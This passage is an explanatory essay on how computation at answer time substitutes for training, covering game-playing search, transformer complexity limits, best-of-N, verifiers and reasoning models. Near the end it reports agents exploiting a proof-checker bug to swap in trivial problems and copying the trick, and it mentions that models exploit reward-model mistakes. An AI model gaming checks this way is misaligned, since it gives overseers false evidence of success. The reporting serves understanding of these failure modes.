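Jones also varied the number of positions the program searched per move during play, from 1 to 512. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training made up for a roughly 15-fold cut in computation during play, and this held down to a search of a single position. At that rate, a program that searched one position per move would need roughly 200 times as much training to match one that searched 512.

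Training with ten times as much compute reduces total compute only if playing would otherwise have used at least about ten times as much as the original training run. The larger run adds nine times the original training compute and saves 14/15 of the compute used in play. A program that answers billions of questions may reach that point, but one built to solve a single hard problem won't.

Jones had thought computation during play was much cheaper than computation in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's later explanation was that a search has to deal with only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. However, the 9×9 board is small enough for perfect play, and the rate at which one kind of computation replaces the other could be quite different in a game that no program has come close to mastering.

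Training is also unusual here because most of its compute goes to generating games by search. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which studied AlphaZero in Connect Four and Pentago, leaves network updates out of its training compute totals because generating the games takes so much more. The same goes for AlphaGo Zero. Its three-day run updated the network on only 1.4 billion positions but involved around 1.6 trillion simulations, assuming games of about 200 moves. So Jones's rate mostly compares searching before the game with searching during it. It provides little evidence about how much more human text could replace a search.

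The figure for poker is far more extreme. Noam Brown, who built champion poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, has said that letting a program think for about 20 seconds per hand helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Nobody could train a model that large, so the figure must be an extrapolation. The programs of that time also used huge tables of strategies for groups of similar situations, rather than neural networks. Such a table ignores differences within each group, while a search could compute a strategy for the specific hand being played. Brown's figure is therefore good evidence that search can help a great deal, but a neural network might have narrowed the gap with much less scaling.

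### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to play chess without search, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that searches, to evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, at 50 milliseconds per move. This produced about 15 billion evaluations, which would take a single copy of Stockfish 24 years. They then trained transformers, the largest with 270 million parameters, to predict the evaluations. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the best score.

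The largest network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. Memorisation can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Against other programs, however, it was rated only 2,299, possibly because they take better advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes. It also had trouble finishing games. When it rated several moves as close to 100% likely to win, it could switch between different ways of winning without completing any, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose in those cases.

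They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same method.

| Elo rating in the tournament | Policy alone | Network scores every legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, largest network | – | 2,299 | – |

Leela's network, scoring each move without search, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero using a search of 400 simulations. The better network thus provided nearly all the improvement that the older one got from search. But search still added 440 points to Leela, almost as much as the 478 it added to AlphaZero, so the strongest player would combine the better network with search.

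A network can improve without getting larger. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, changed how a transformer represents the relations between squares, because a distant square on a diagonal can matter more to a bishop than an adjacent one. Their network of about 240 million parameters scored 2,347 in a single pass, slightly more than the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. A long search is of little use if the program misjudges the positions at the end of it, and the network could judge some positions that search got wrong. In one game the weaker side had built a fortress, a defence that the opponent can't break down. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated the other side as winning easily, but the network put the probability of a draw at 76%.

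But these networks all learned from search. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on Stockfish's evaluations, and Monroe and Chalmers used games in which an earlier program had examined 600 positions per move. Their results show that a network can learn much of what a search finds, but someone still had to run the search to produce the training data.

### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that plays without search might rely entirely on patterns, or it might have learned to look ahead within a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela's policy network on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. Leela holds separate information for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for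 each token, so the researchers could alter the information at one square and see whether the chosen move changed.

The researchers replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square of the third move, h4 in the example, disrupted the network's choice of first move unusually strongly. In one layer, the average effect was large enough to cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. A simple program that read the network's internal activity could predict the third move 92% of the time.

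This is good evidence of look-ahead, but a search compares several lines of play, not just one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

But the network sometimes finds the right move and then plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right move, sometimes one that led to checkmate in two, and the final layers replaced it with a safer one. The network's look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's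 threats, it solved 72% of them.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether Leela's training caused the failures. They ran the search that normally generates its training targets on the same puzzles, and on average 93% of the visits went to the right move. The targets would have been correct, but such positions are probably too rare to have come up in training. Most of these puzzles involve sacrificing a piece, which is usually a bad idea. Amortised inference is weakest in rare cases like these, but the full program finds the right moves when given enough search.

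### Does somebody have to program the planning?

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of how a game works and searches with that model instead of the exact rules. People have cited it on both sides of the argument about whether larger networks are enough. The blogger who argued in 2020 that GPT-3's layers left too little room for search also used tree search as an example of something neural networks can't do efficiently. Engineers programmed AlphaZero to search, and the blogger guessed that an ordinary network trained to carry out the same search might be a million times less efficient.

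One commenter replied that nearly all of MuZero's strength came from its network, and that search added only a little, mostly by catching the occasional blunder. He pointed out that researchers had built networks that construct and evaluate their own search trees. He also cited Jones's result and bet that a larger network with ten to a thousand times more computation could match MuZero without search.

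Another commenter objected that the MuZero paper never tested the program without search in chess or Go, and that AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without it. Jessica Hamrick and other DeepMind researchers had since removed the search from a MuZero trained on 9×9 Go, and it then played worse than a program of strong amateur level. But they found that planning helped most during training, and that looking two steps ahead was often nearly as good as a deep search.

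The blogger then narrowed his claim, saying only that any particular kind of network will be very inefficient at some computations. That is much easier to defend, but it no longer implies that tree search is one of them. MuZero isn't evidence that planning can be left to the network either, because its engineers wrote the search by hand and the program learned only the model of the game. Thomas Bush and colleagues, whom Sandmann and colleagues cite, provide better evidence. They found planning inside a network that had learned Sokoban through reinforcement learning, with no search program to imitate. So some planning can emerge without anybody programming it. It is still unknown whether it can become as good as a hand-written search, and how much computation that would take.

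### When there are no exact rules and no certain winner

AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go to work out the exact position after each move and to score finished games. It could therefore play millions of games without simulation errors and learn from a reliable result each time. Playing against itself also gave it an opponent of the right strength at every stage.

Most problems lack the simulator and clear score that games provide. A company planning its next year has no simulator that shows how customers will respond to a new price. It gets one result, a year later, and its managers may disagree about whether the plan worked. MuZero learned a model good enough to search with, but it did so by playing enormous numbers of games that still had exact rules and scores.

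Searching with a poor model can do harm. A search picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and with thousands of plans to choose from, that will often be one whose value the model has overestimated. This also happens in Go, but the program then plays the bad move, loses, and learns a better value from the result. Without a reliable result, training the network on the plans the search picked would teach it the same mistake.

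Mathematics and programming are closer to Go because they have reliable verifiers. Wei and colleagues report that tree search with language models works best on such problems, often with gains of 10% to 40% over generating a single answer. But a proof can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and a half-finished proof is hard to score. For an essay or a business strategy, the judge may be no better than the writer. Expert iteration works only as long as search produces better answers than the network would alone, which it may not do with such a weak judge.

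## Has it been proved that a single pass through a transformer is not enough?

Turning off the search in a game-playing program shows how much that program loses without it, but a better network might lose less. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, offers a way to prove that no network of a given kind can solve a problem. Researchers have partly done this for transformers. If a widely believed conjecture is true, there are step-by-step problems that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve at every length in a single pass, though a transformer can solve them by writing out the steps.

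### Steps that have to wait

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gathers information for every token from other tokens, and the network then processes that information. Any computation that depends on a layer's result has to wait for the next layer. A network with 100 layers can therefore do only about 100 steps in sequence, though each step can include an enormous amount of computation. A longer input adds computation to each step without adding more steps.

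Some problems look more sequential than they are. The four steps in ((7 + 9) × 4 − 6) × 8 don't have to be done in order, because multiplying out the brackets gives 7 × 4 × 8 + 9 × 4 × 8 − 6 × 8, and a network could work out those three terms at the same time. The total is 464, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11, as before. The same trick works on longer sums of this pattern.

Nobody knows such a trick for shuffled cups. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone keeps swapping pairs of them.

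| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 1 and 5 | A E B D C |

A model that writes one line per swap needs only the previous line and the current swap to produce each line. A few layers are enough for that, however long the series is.

In a single pass, the model has to work out the final row from the list of swaps without writing anything down. It can't just count how often each swap occurs, because the order matters. Doing the first two swaps in the table in reverse order would give E B A D C. But it can merge neighbouring swaps. Any series of swaps amounts to one of 120 rearrangements, so a lookup table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries is enough to merge any two rearrangements into one. The model could merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds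 for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, and nobody has found a method that keeps it fixed without making the model impossibly large.

### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit using circuits, which are networks of simple gates whose inputs and outputs are 0s and 1s. The theorists sort problems into classes by which circuits or programs can solve them.

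- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, using threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow only as some power of the input length.
- NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes only two inputs. The method of merging swaps in pairs fits into this class.
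- P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as some power of the input length. It is the usual formal stand-in for "has an efficient algorithm".

Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and everything in NC¹ is also in P. Most complexity theorists think the three classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a TC⁰ circuit can simulate a single pass through any transformer with a fixed number of layers. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have at most on the order of log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens, which is enough to record a token's position. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all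 known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting. TC⁰ also includes the cup problem with four cups. The possible rearrangements of five cups have a more complicated structure, and David Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into one of tracking five objects. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five cups through every series of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

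Other problems are probably even harder, such as deciding whether a list of facts and if-then rules leads to a contradiction. A transformer can't do this in a single pass for lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals P, which would be much more surprising.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit arises because chips can process all of a transformer's tokens in parallel, the same property that made transformers successful by letting developers train them on huge amounts of text. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. Any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits. They add that the limits could be useful if ruling out complicated computations makes learning easier, but they have no evidence that it does.

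### What written steps add

The proof for a single pass does not apply to a model that reads its own output. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much more a transformer can compute as its chain of thought gets longer.

| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | For 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
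| About log *n* | 10 | Perhaps slightly more, though nobody has found a specific problem where it helps |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking five cups |
| About *n*² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists on a map of one-way links |
| Any power of *n* | – | Exactly the problems in P |

(A finite-state machine reads its input once, symbol by symbol, and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For the cups there are 120 states.)

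The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records what the machine did in one step. The next step depends on the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape, so the transformer uses attention to find the last token that recorded a change there. It can therefore imitate *t* steps of the machine by writing *t* tokens. The construction requires slightly unusual versions of some of the transformer's parts, but the upper limits in the table also hold for ordinary transformers.

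The result for short chains explains why Gai and colleagues could prove that about log *n* written steps are not enough to find routes on every one-way map, assuming that this problem needs more than log *n* bits of working memory. Even with about *n* steps, a transformer can't check strings against every grammar of the kind used to define programming languages, unless the check takes only about *n*² steps on a Turing machine. The best general method for this check uses matrix multiplication, so faster matrix multiplication brings it closer to *n*². A result in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, an index of OpenAI's AI-generated theorems as of October 2026, reduces the exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25.

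*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves a similar result for circuits. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, working out one gate at a time. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems that are hard to do in parallel, including a form of the cup problem, combining rearrangements. For that problem, the chain of thought was the partial results, like the rows of the table of swaps. Writing the steps greatly raised accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

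Feng and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023 with arithmetic modulo a prime number. Their problems could have nested brackets on both sides of a multiplication sign, so multiplying everything out may produce far too many terms. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve all such problems directly but can solve them step by step. In their experiments, transformers failed to learn to give the answers directly but learned to solve the problems when the training examples showed the steps.

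### Proofs with and without a conjecture

Some limits on a single pass have been proved without relying on any conjecture. Li and colleagues show that if the numbers inside a network have a fixed number of bits however long the input is, a single pass is confined to AC⁰, a class of problems proved to be smaller than TC⁰. AC⁰ does not include parity, the problem of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A model that writes "odd" or "even" after each digit can solve it easily. But results like this depend on details such as how the network rounds its numbers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists many such choices that affect what a transformer can compute in theory, including the type of attention and the numerical precision.

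Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved another unconditional limit in 2024. Their task is a chain of lookups, in which each result determines where to look next. For a chain of *L* lookups, the width of a language model with *L* layers must grow as some power of the input length. One more layer makes the task far easier, so the result proves that depth matters but doesn't rule out that a slightly deeper network could do the task.

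For the five cups, the proof still depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different. Nobody is close to proving that, because it is very hard to show that a problem needs a large circuit. For parity, the best known result is that a threshold circuit with *d* layers needs roughly *n* to the power of 1 + 1/2.41*ᵈ* connections. With five layers and a million inputs, that is only about 19% more than a million connections. Even the best confirmed results for general circuits on comparable problems show only that the number of gates must grow in proportion to the input. In November 2026, an OpenAI model produced a preprint arguing that checking a list for duplicates takes slightly more than that, but specialists have yet to confirm the argument, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

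People believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ mainly because many have tried and failed to prove that they are equal. This kind of evidence has looked weaker since October 2026.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which complexity theorists had used for decades to argue that particular problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2*ᶜⁿ* steps, for some constant *c* above zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √log *n* steps, up to constants in the exponent, which eventually grows more slowly than 2*ᶜⁿ* for any such *c*. A strong version of the hypothesis held that, as the conditions involve more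 variables, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all 2*ⁿ* choices. That version is also false because it implies the ordinary one, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

None of the limits on transformers described here depends on either hypothesis. Some limits on a single pass depend on the assumption that TC⁰ differs from a larger class, such as NC¹ or P, and others need no assumption. The limit on short chains of thought depends on the assumption that route-finding needs more than a tiny working memory. Merrill and Sabharwal also list satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT, among the problems that a single pass can't solve. That still follows if TC⁰ differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the new algorithm is much too slow to be evidence that the two classes are equal. The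 algorithm also doesn't affect the theorems about what transformers can do with a chain of thought, because their proofs construct the transformer.

The refutation does affect some theorems about how fast a computer can run a transformer. In 2023, for example, Josh Alman and Zhao Song used the strong hypothesis to argue that computing attention sometimes takes a number of steps close to the square of the input length. Their argument no longer establishes this, but Fortnow points out that a false hypothesis can have true consequences, so the conclusion may still be true.

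The indirect effect is that unproved conjectures look less secure. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, published a note he had drafted two years earlier on why he believed several of them (Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026)). His main reason for believing three of them was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. AI systems have now refuted all three, though two of them only barely. One of the three held that no algorithm could search a list of *n* numbers for three that add up to zero in substantially fewer than *n*² steps, and the new algorithm takes about *n* to the power of 1.9992.

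Gasarch gave a better reason for believing that P differs from NP: an efficient algorithm for satisfiability would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. He wished that the other three conjectures had similar support. The conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ does, because Barrington's theorem implies that a way to track five cups in a fixed number of layers would let us rewrite every circuit in NC¹ with a fixed number of layers. This is a reason to trust the conjecture more than the three that were disproved, although NC¹ is a much smaller class than NP, and it would be less surprising if NC¹ equaled TC⁰ than if NP equaled P.

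### How long is too long?

The theorems apply to inputs that can grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when the input is short. Even if merging two rearrangements took four layers, GPT-3's 96 layers would allow 24 rounds of merging, enough for about 17 million swaps, and GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens. The theorems therefore don't rule out that a network of GPT-3's depth could track five cups through every series of swaps that fits in its input.

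Scaling also increases the number of layers, which the theorems hold fixed. GPT-3 has twice as many layers as GPT-2, and with the merging method, doubling the layers squares the number of swaps a network can handle. Depth may not keep growing at that rate. In the comments on Computational Complexity (2025), one reader noted that the big companies had stopped publishing their layer counts, and another had the impression that newer networks were getting wider and shallower because such networks are faster to train in parallel.

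In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal went on to study networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that running the same layers a logarithmic number of times can do strictly more than writing a logarithmic number of steps. Route-finding shows why. In the first round, a network can record which places are one link apart; in the next, which are at most two apart; then four, then eight. Ten rounds cover routes of up to 512 links if the network has room to store a result for every pair of places, whereas ten written tokens can hold very few of those results.

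A deeper network would track the cups with less computation than writing out the swaps. Merging 1,000 swaps takes 10 rounds, or 40 layers at four layers a round, whereas writing 1,000 lines takes thousands of passes. But many problems in P have no known shortcut of this kind. Working through a long list of if-then rules, where each conclusion may be needed for the next, seems to take a number of rounds that grows almost as fast as the number of conclusions. A thousand-step deduction might then need thousands of layers, and writing out the steps is the only practical way for a transformer to do it.

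The theorems also concern exact answers on every input, and a model that is right 99% of the time might be good enough. This matters less for the cups, at least if each step can be any rearrangement. One can disguise a series by inserting a random shuffle after each step and undoing it just before the next. Once each step is merged with the shuffles around it, the series looks completely random, but its answer still reveals the answer to the original. Anyone with a network that was right on 99% of random series could therefore solve a difficult one by disguising it many times and taking the most common answer to the original. So if no small circuit of fixed depth can track the cups exactly, none can do it reliably on random series either. Nobody has a comparable argument for most everyday reasoning.

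### Existence and training

Like the universal approximation theorem, all these theorems are about whether suitable parameters exist, not whether training will find them. A fixed number of layers is enough for multiplication, yet the models that Kreitner and colleagues tested were bad at it. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps. That fits the theory, but many of those problems were small enough that a network of GPT-4's size could in principle have solved them in a single pass. So the failures reflect what GPT-4 had learned at least as much as the limits of its design.

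Similarly, a transformer that writes out its steps can in theory imitate any computer, but it may never learn to do so. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that in some simplified cases, ordinary training teaches a small transformer to keep track of a changing state, and that the transformer can then handle longer sequences than it was trained on. Such proofs are far from covering a language model trained on web pages.

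### Which claim do the theorems support?

The theorems support the weak claim, that human-level intelligence needs more computation at answer time than a single pass provides. They support it only to the extent that intelligence involves long chains of dependent steps with no shortcut. It very likely does, since proofs, programs and plans are full of such chains, but this is a judgement that the theorems don't prove.

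The theorems don't support the middle claim. A base model already generates text one token at a time and reads what it has written, so it has all the extra power that the theorems show a chain of thought adds. Experiments are needed to show whether it uses that power well without further training.

The mathematics provides an argument in principle against the strong claim that written reasoning is not enough either. Search programs and planners with world models are computer programs, and a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can imitate any computer program that runs in a reasonable number of steps. The chain of thought could be absurdly long, however. By a rough count, AlphaGo Zero's search takes about ten trillion multiplications per move, and a transformer that wrote out each one would need at least that many tokens.

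## How do language models use extra computation at answer time, and what does it buy?

In practice, developers have a language model write one or more chains of reasoning, and a person, program or model may then choose among the results. This is much simpler than a tree search, which a language model could in principle write out in full. The gain from this extra computation depends mostly on how often the model reaches a right answer and on whether whoever or whatever chooses can recognise it.

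### One chain, then a vote

In 2022, researchers found that models solve more problems if the prompt includes a few worked examples. The model copies the format, writing its own steps before the answer. Nothing checks the steps, and each one builds on the text before it, so an early mistake often carries through to the end. Wei and colleagues give this as a reason to move beyond a single chain of steps. If each step is right nine times in ten, a chain of 20 steps is entirely correct only about 12% of the time.

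Majority voting generates many chains for the same question. The chains can differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. A program then counts the final answers, ignoring the reasoning, and returns the most common one. If 30% of a model's chains reach the right answer and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the right answer will almost certainly win given enough chains, even though most of them are wrong. But if a wrong answer appears in 30% of chains and the right one in only 10%, voting over many chains lowers the chance of a right answer from 10% to almost zero. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, so it works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for essays.

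More chains can still help when the right answer is rare. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

With *p* at 2%, ten tries include at least one right answer about 18% of the time, and 100 tries do about 87% of the time. But 100 tries contain only two right answers on average. If the model makes one particular mistake 10% of the time, that mistake will appear about ten times and win the vote. To benefit from the extra tries, developers need a verifier that can identify the right answer.

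### Picking the best of many

In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N answers, a verifier scores each one, and a program returns the highest-scoring one. When tests or a proof checker can't score the answers, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to estimate how good each answer is.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues took up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics and programming and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample was right. Coverage grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, over four orders of magnitude, according to the online guide *Test-Time Compute Scaling*. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one sample per bug. With 250 samples it fixed 56%, more than the best single-sample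 systems of the time, according to another guide, *test time scaling*.

The bugs differed widely in difficulty. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing every bug with each sample, 20 samples would have fixed 97% of them. Instead, 250 samples left 44% unfixed. The model's chance on most of those must have been below 1% per sample, because at 1%, 250 samples would fix a bug about 92% of the time.

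Uneven difficulty can also explain the logarithmic trend. If each try solves a problem with probability *p*, success becomes likely after about 1/*p* tries, and further tries soon add almost nothing. But if a benchmark has equally many problems with *p* near 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, each tenfold increase in tries makes one more group of problems likely to be solved.

The 56% figure relies on the benchmark's own tests to identify the working fixes. Brown and colleagues found that some of those tests gave inconsistent results, rejected good fixes or accepted bad ones, and many real bugs come with no test at all. On a set of competition mathematics problems, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the coverage of a small Llama model from about 83% to 98%. But when majority voting or a reward model had to choose the answer without automatic tests, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

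An imperfect verifier limits how much extra samples can help. Suppose again that 2% of answers are right, and that the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 200 right ones and 98 wrong ones. An answer picked at random from those is right 67% of the time, and drawing a million samples wouldn't change that. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, the limit falls to 17%. Choosing the highest-scoring answer can be even worse because, like planning with a poor model, it favours options whose value is overestimated.

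### Scoring unfinished answers

Tree search is meant to abandon bad chains early. The model proposes several possible next steps, a scorer rates each unfinished solution, and the program continues from the most promising ones until it has a complete answer. Many versions adapt AlphaGo Zero's search, using the language model for the first guess at what to do next, but they are much smaller. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues list typical settings of 16 to 128 simulations per problem, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 per move.

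Checking each step can greatly reduce the number of steps a program has to generate. If a problem has 20 steps and each is right 90% of the time, a program that can check only the final answer needs about eight full attempts on average, or 164 steps. One that can check every step, and replace a wrong one immediately, needs about 22.

The search's success then depends heavily on the scorer. Some systems train a process reward model, which rates individual steps. Others rate only finished answers, which is easier but gives the search little guidance along the way. A third option is to have the language model judge its own steps. This avoids training a second model, but the misunderstanding that caused a mistake may well lead the model to approve it. A poor scorer can make the search drop the only good line of reasoning because it looks odd, or use all its compute on a bad line that reads well.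 Wei and colleagues call search fragile in tasks such as answering questions from retrieved documents, where scores are noisy.

In another kind of tree, each node is a complete solution and each branch is a rewrite of it, so the search looks for the best draft instead of the best next step. This suits problems where a mistake is easier to see in a finished answer than in a partial one.

### A small model with more tries, or a larger model?

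In August 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared using computation for extra tries with using it for a larger network. They found that a small model that used computation well at answer time could beat one 14 times larger for the same total computation, according to the online chapter *Test-time compute*.

Snell and colleagues sorted competition mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty by how often their small model got them right. They then tried search guided by a process reward model and, separately, had a model trained to revise its own work write a series of improved answers. Easy problems benefited most from revision, since the first attempt was usually on the right track. Harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. By choosing the method to suit the difficulty, they matched best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation.

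A fair comparison with a larger model has to include the cost of training it, and so it depends on how much people will use it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. A model *M* times larger multiplies both costs by *M*. If developers keep the small model and spend the difference on longer answers, they can multiply its tokens per question by

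*M* + 3(*M* − 1) × (training tokens / answering tokens),

where the answering tokens are all those the small model would otherwise have generated over its lifetime. For a model 14 times larger:

| Answering tokens compared with training tokens | Extra tokens the small model can afford per question |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 404 times as many |
| Equally many | 53 times as many |
| Ten times as many | 18 times as many |

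The small model therefore has its biggest advantage when people will ask it few questions. Snell and colleagues found that it did well on easy and medium problems, especially in that case. On the hardest problems, extra computation at answer time helped very little and the larger model won. This fits the formula for *k* tries. When *p* is close to zero, even hundreds of tries help little, but a better network helps because it raises *p*.

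A more recent study, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examines whether governments can still regulate models by the size of their training runs. It estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation at answer time. Jones's figure for Hex was 15, which is surprisingly close for such a different task. The figure of 25 is an average that obscures a pattern Snell and colleagues also found. Larger models gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones.

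### Training a model to use a long chain

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, does much of this in a single chain of thought, a long text in which the model tries an approach, detects a problem, and goes back to try another. OpenAI said little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes each chain more or less likely according to

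(its mark − the group's average mark) / (the standard deviation of the marks).

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average mark is 0.25. Each chain with a right answer scores about +1.7, and each chain with a wrong one scores about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek first applied this to a base model without showing it any worked solutions. During training, the chains grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to check and revise its own work, because chains that did so were right more often. On AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, its score rose from 15.6% to 71%. Majority voting over 64 chains raised that to 86.7%, so the older methods can still add to the gains from the new one. DeepSeek also reported that it could not get tree search or process reward models to work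 well at scale. Tree search struggled because text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and process reward models failed because the model learned to exploit their mistakes.

A reasoning model needs only the question, and nobody has to choose among its answers. It can still pursue a bad idea for thousands of tokens or abandon a right answer. It may also take far too long on an easy question. Some newer systems therefore learn how much computation to use, and when to look something up or run a program. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "learning to scale".

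OpenAI announced o1 with a chart on which its AIME accuracy rose in a straight line as computation at answer time increased. *Scaling inference*, a January 2025 article on o1 and its successor o3, explains that the chart's horizontal axis was logarithmic. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people got excited because they misread charts of this kind. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. If ten times as much computation adds 15 points, going from 30% to 75% takes 1,000 times as much, and the last 15 points account for 900 times the original amount.

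### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run programs or edit files, and act on the results. In a typical team, one agent divides a task, others work on the parts at the same time, and one agent combines the results. Each agent has its own context, the text it can take into account at once, so a team can work through far more material than a single agent can.

The most certain benefit of using multiple agents is speed. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours, including 20 hours of steps that have to happen in order. Ten agents could finish in 28 hours, but a thousand would still need slightly more than 20. The team uses at least as many tokens as the single agent, and more when the agents write to each other.

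It is less clear whether a team can solve problems that its members could not. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that today's teams gain mostly from working in parallel and only a little from specialisation. They leave open whether copies of one model, given different instructions, can achieve more together than separately. Copies also tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose that *p* is 4% on half of the problems and zero on the rest. The average is 2%, but 100 agents would solve only 49% of the problems, compared with the 87% that the formula gives when *p* is 2% on all of them.

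Mistakes can also spread through a team. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A large team whose answers are checked by a fixed verifier is in effect doing best-of-N with a very large N, so it is likely to find the verifier's weaknesses as well as right answers.

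### Puzzles that larger models did not solve

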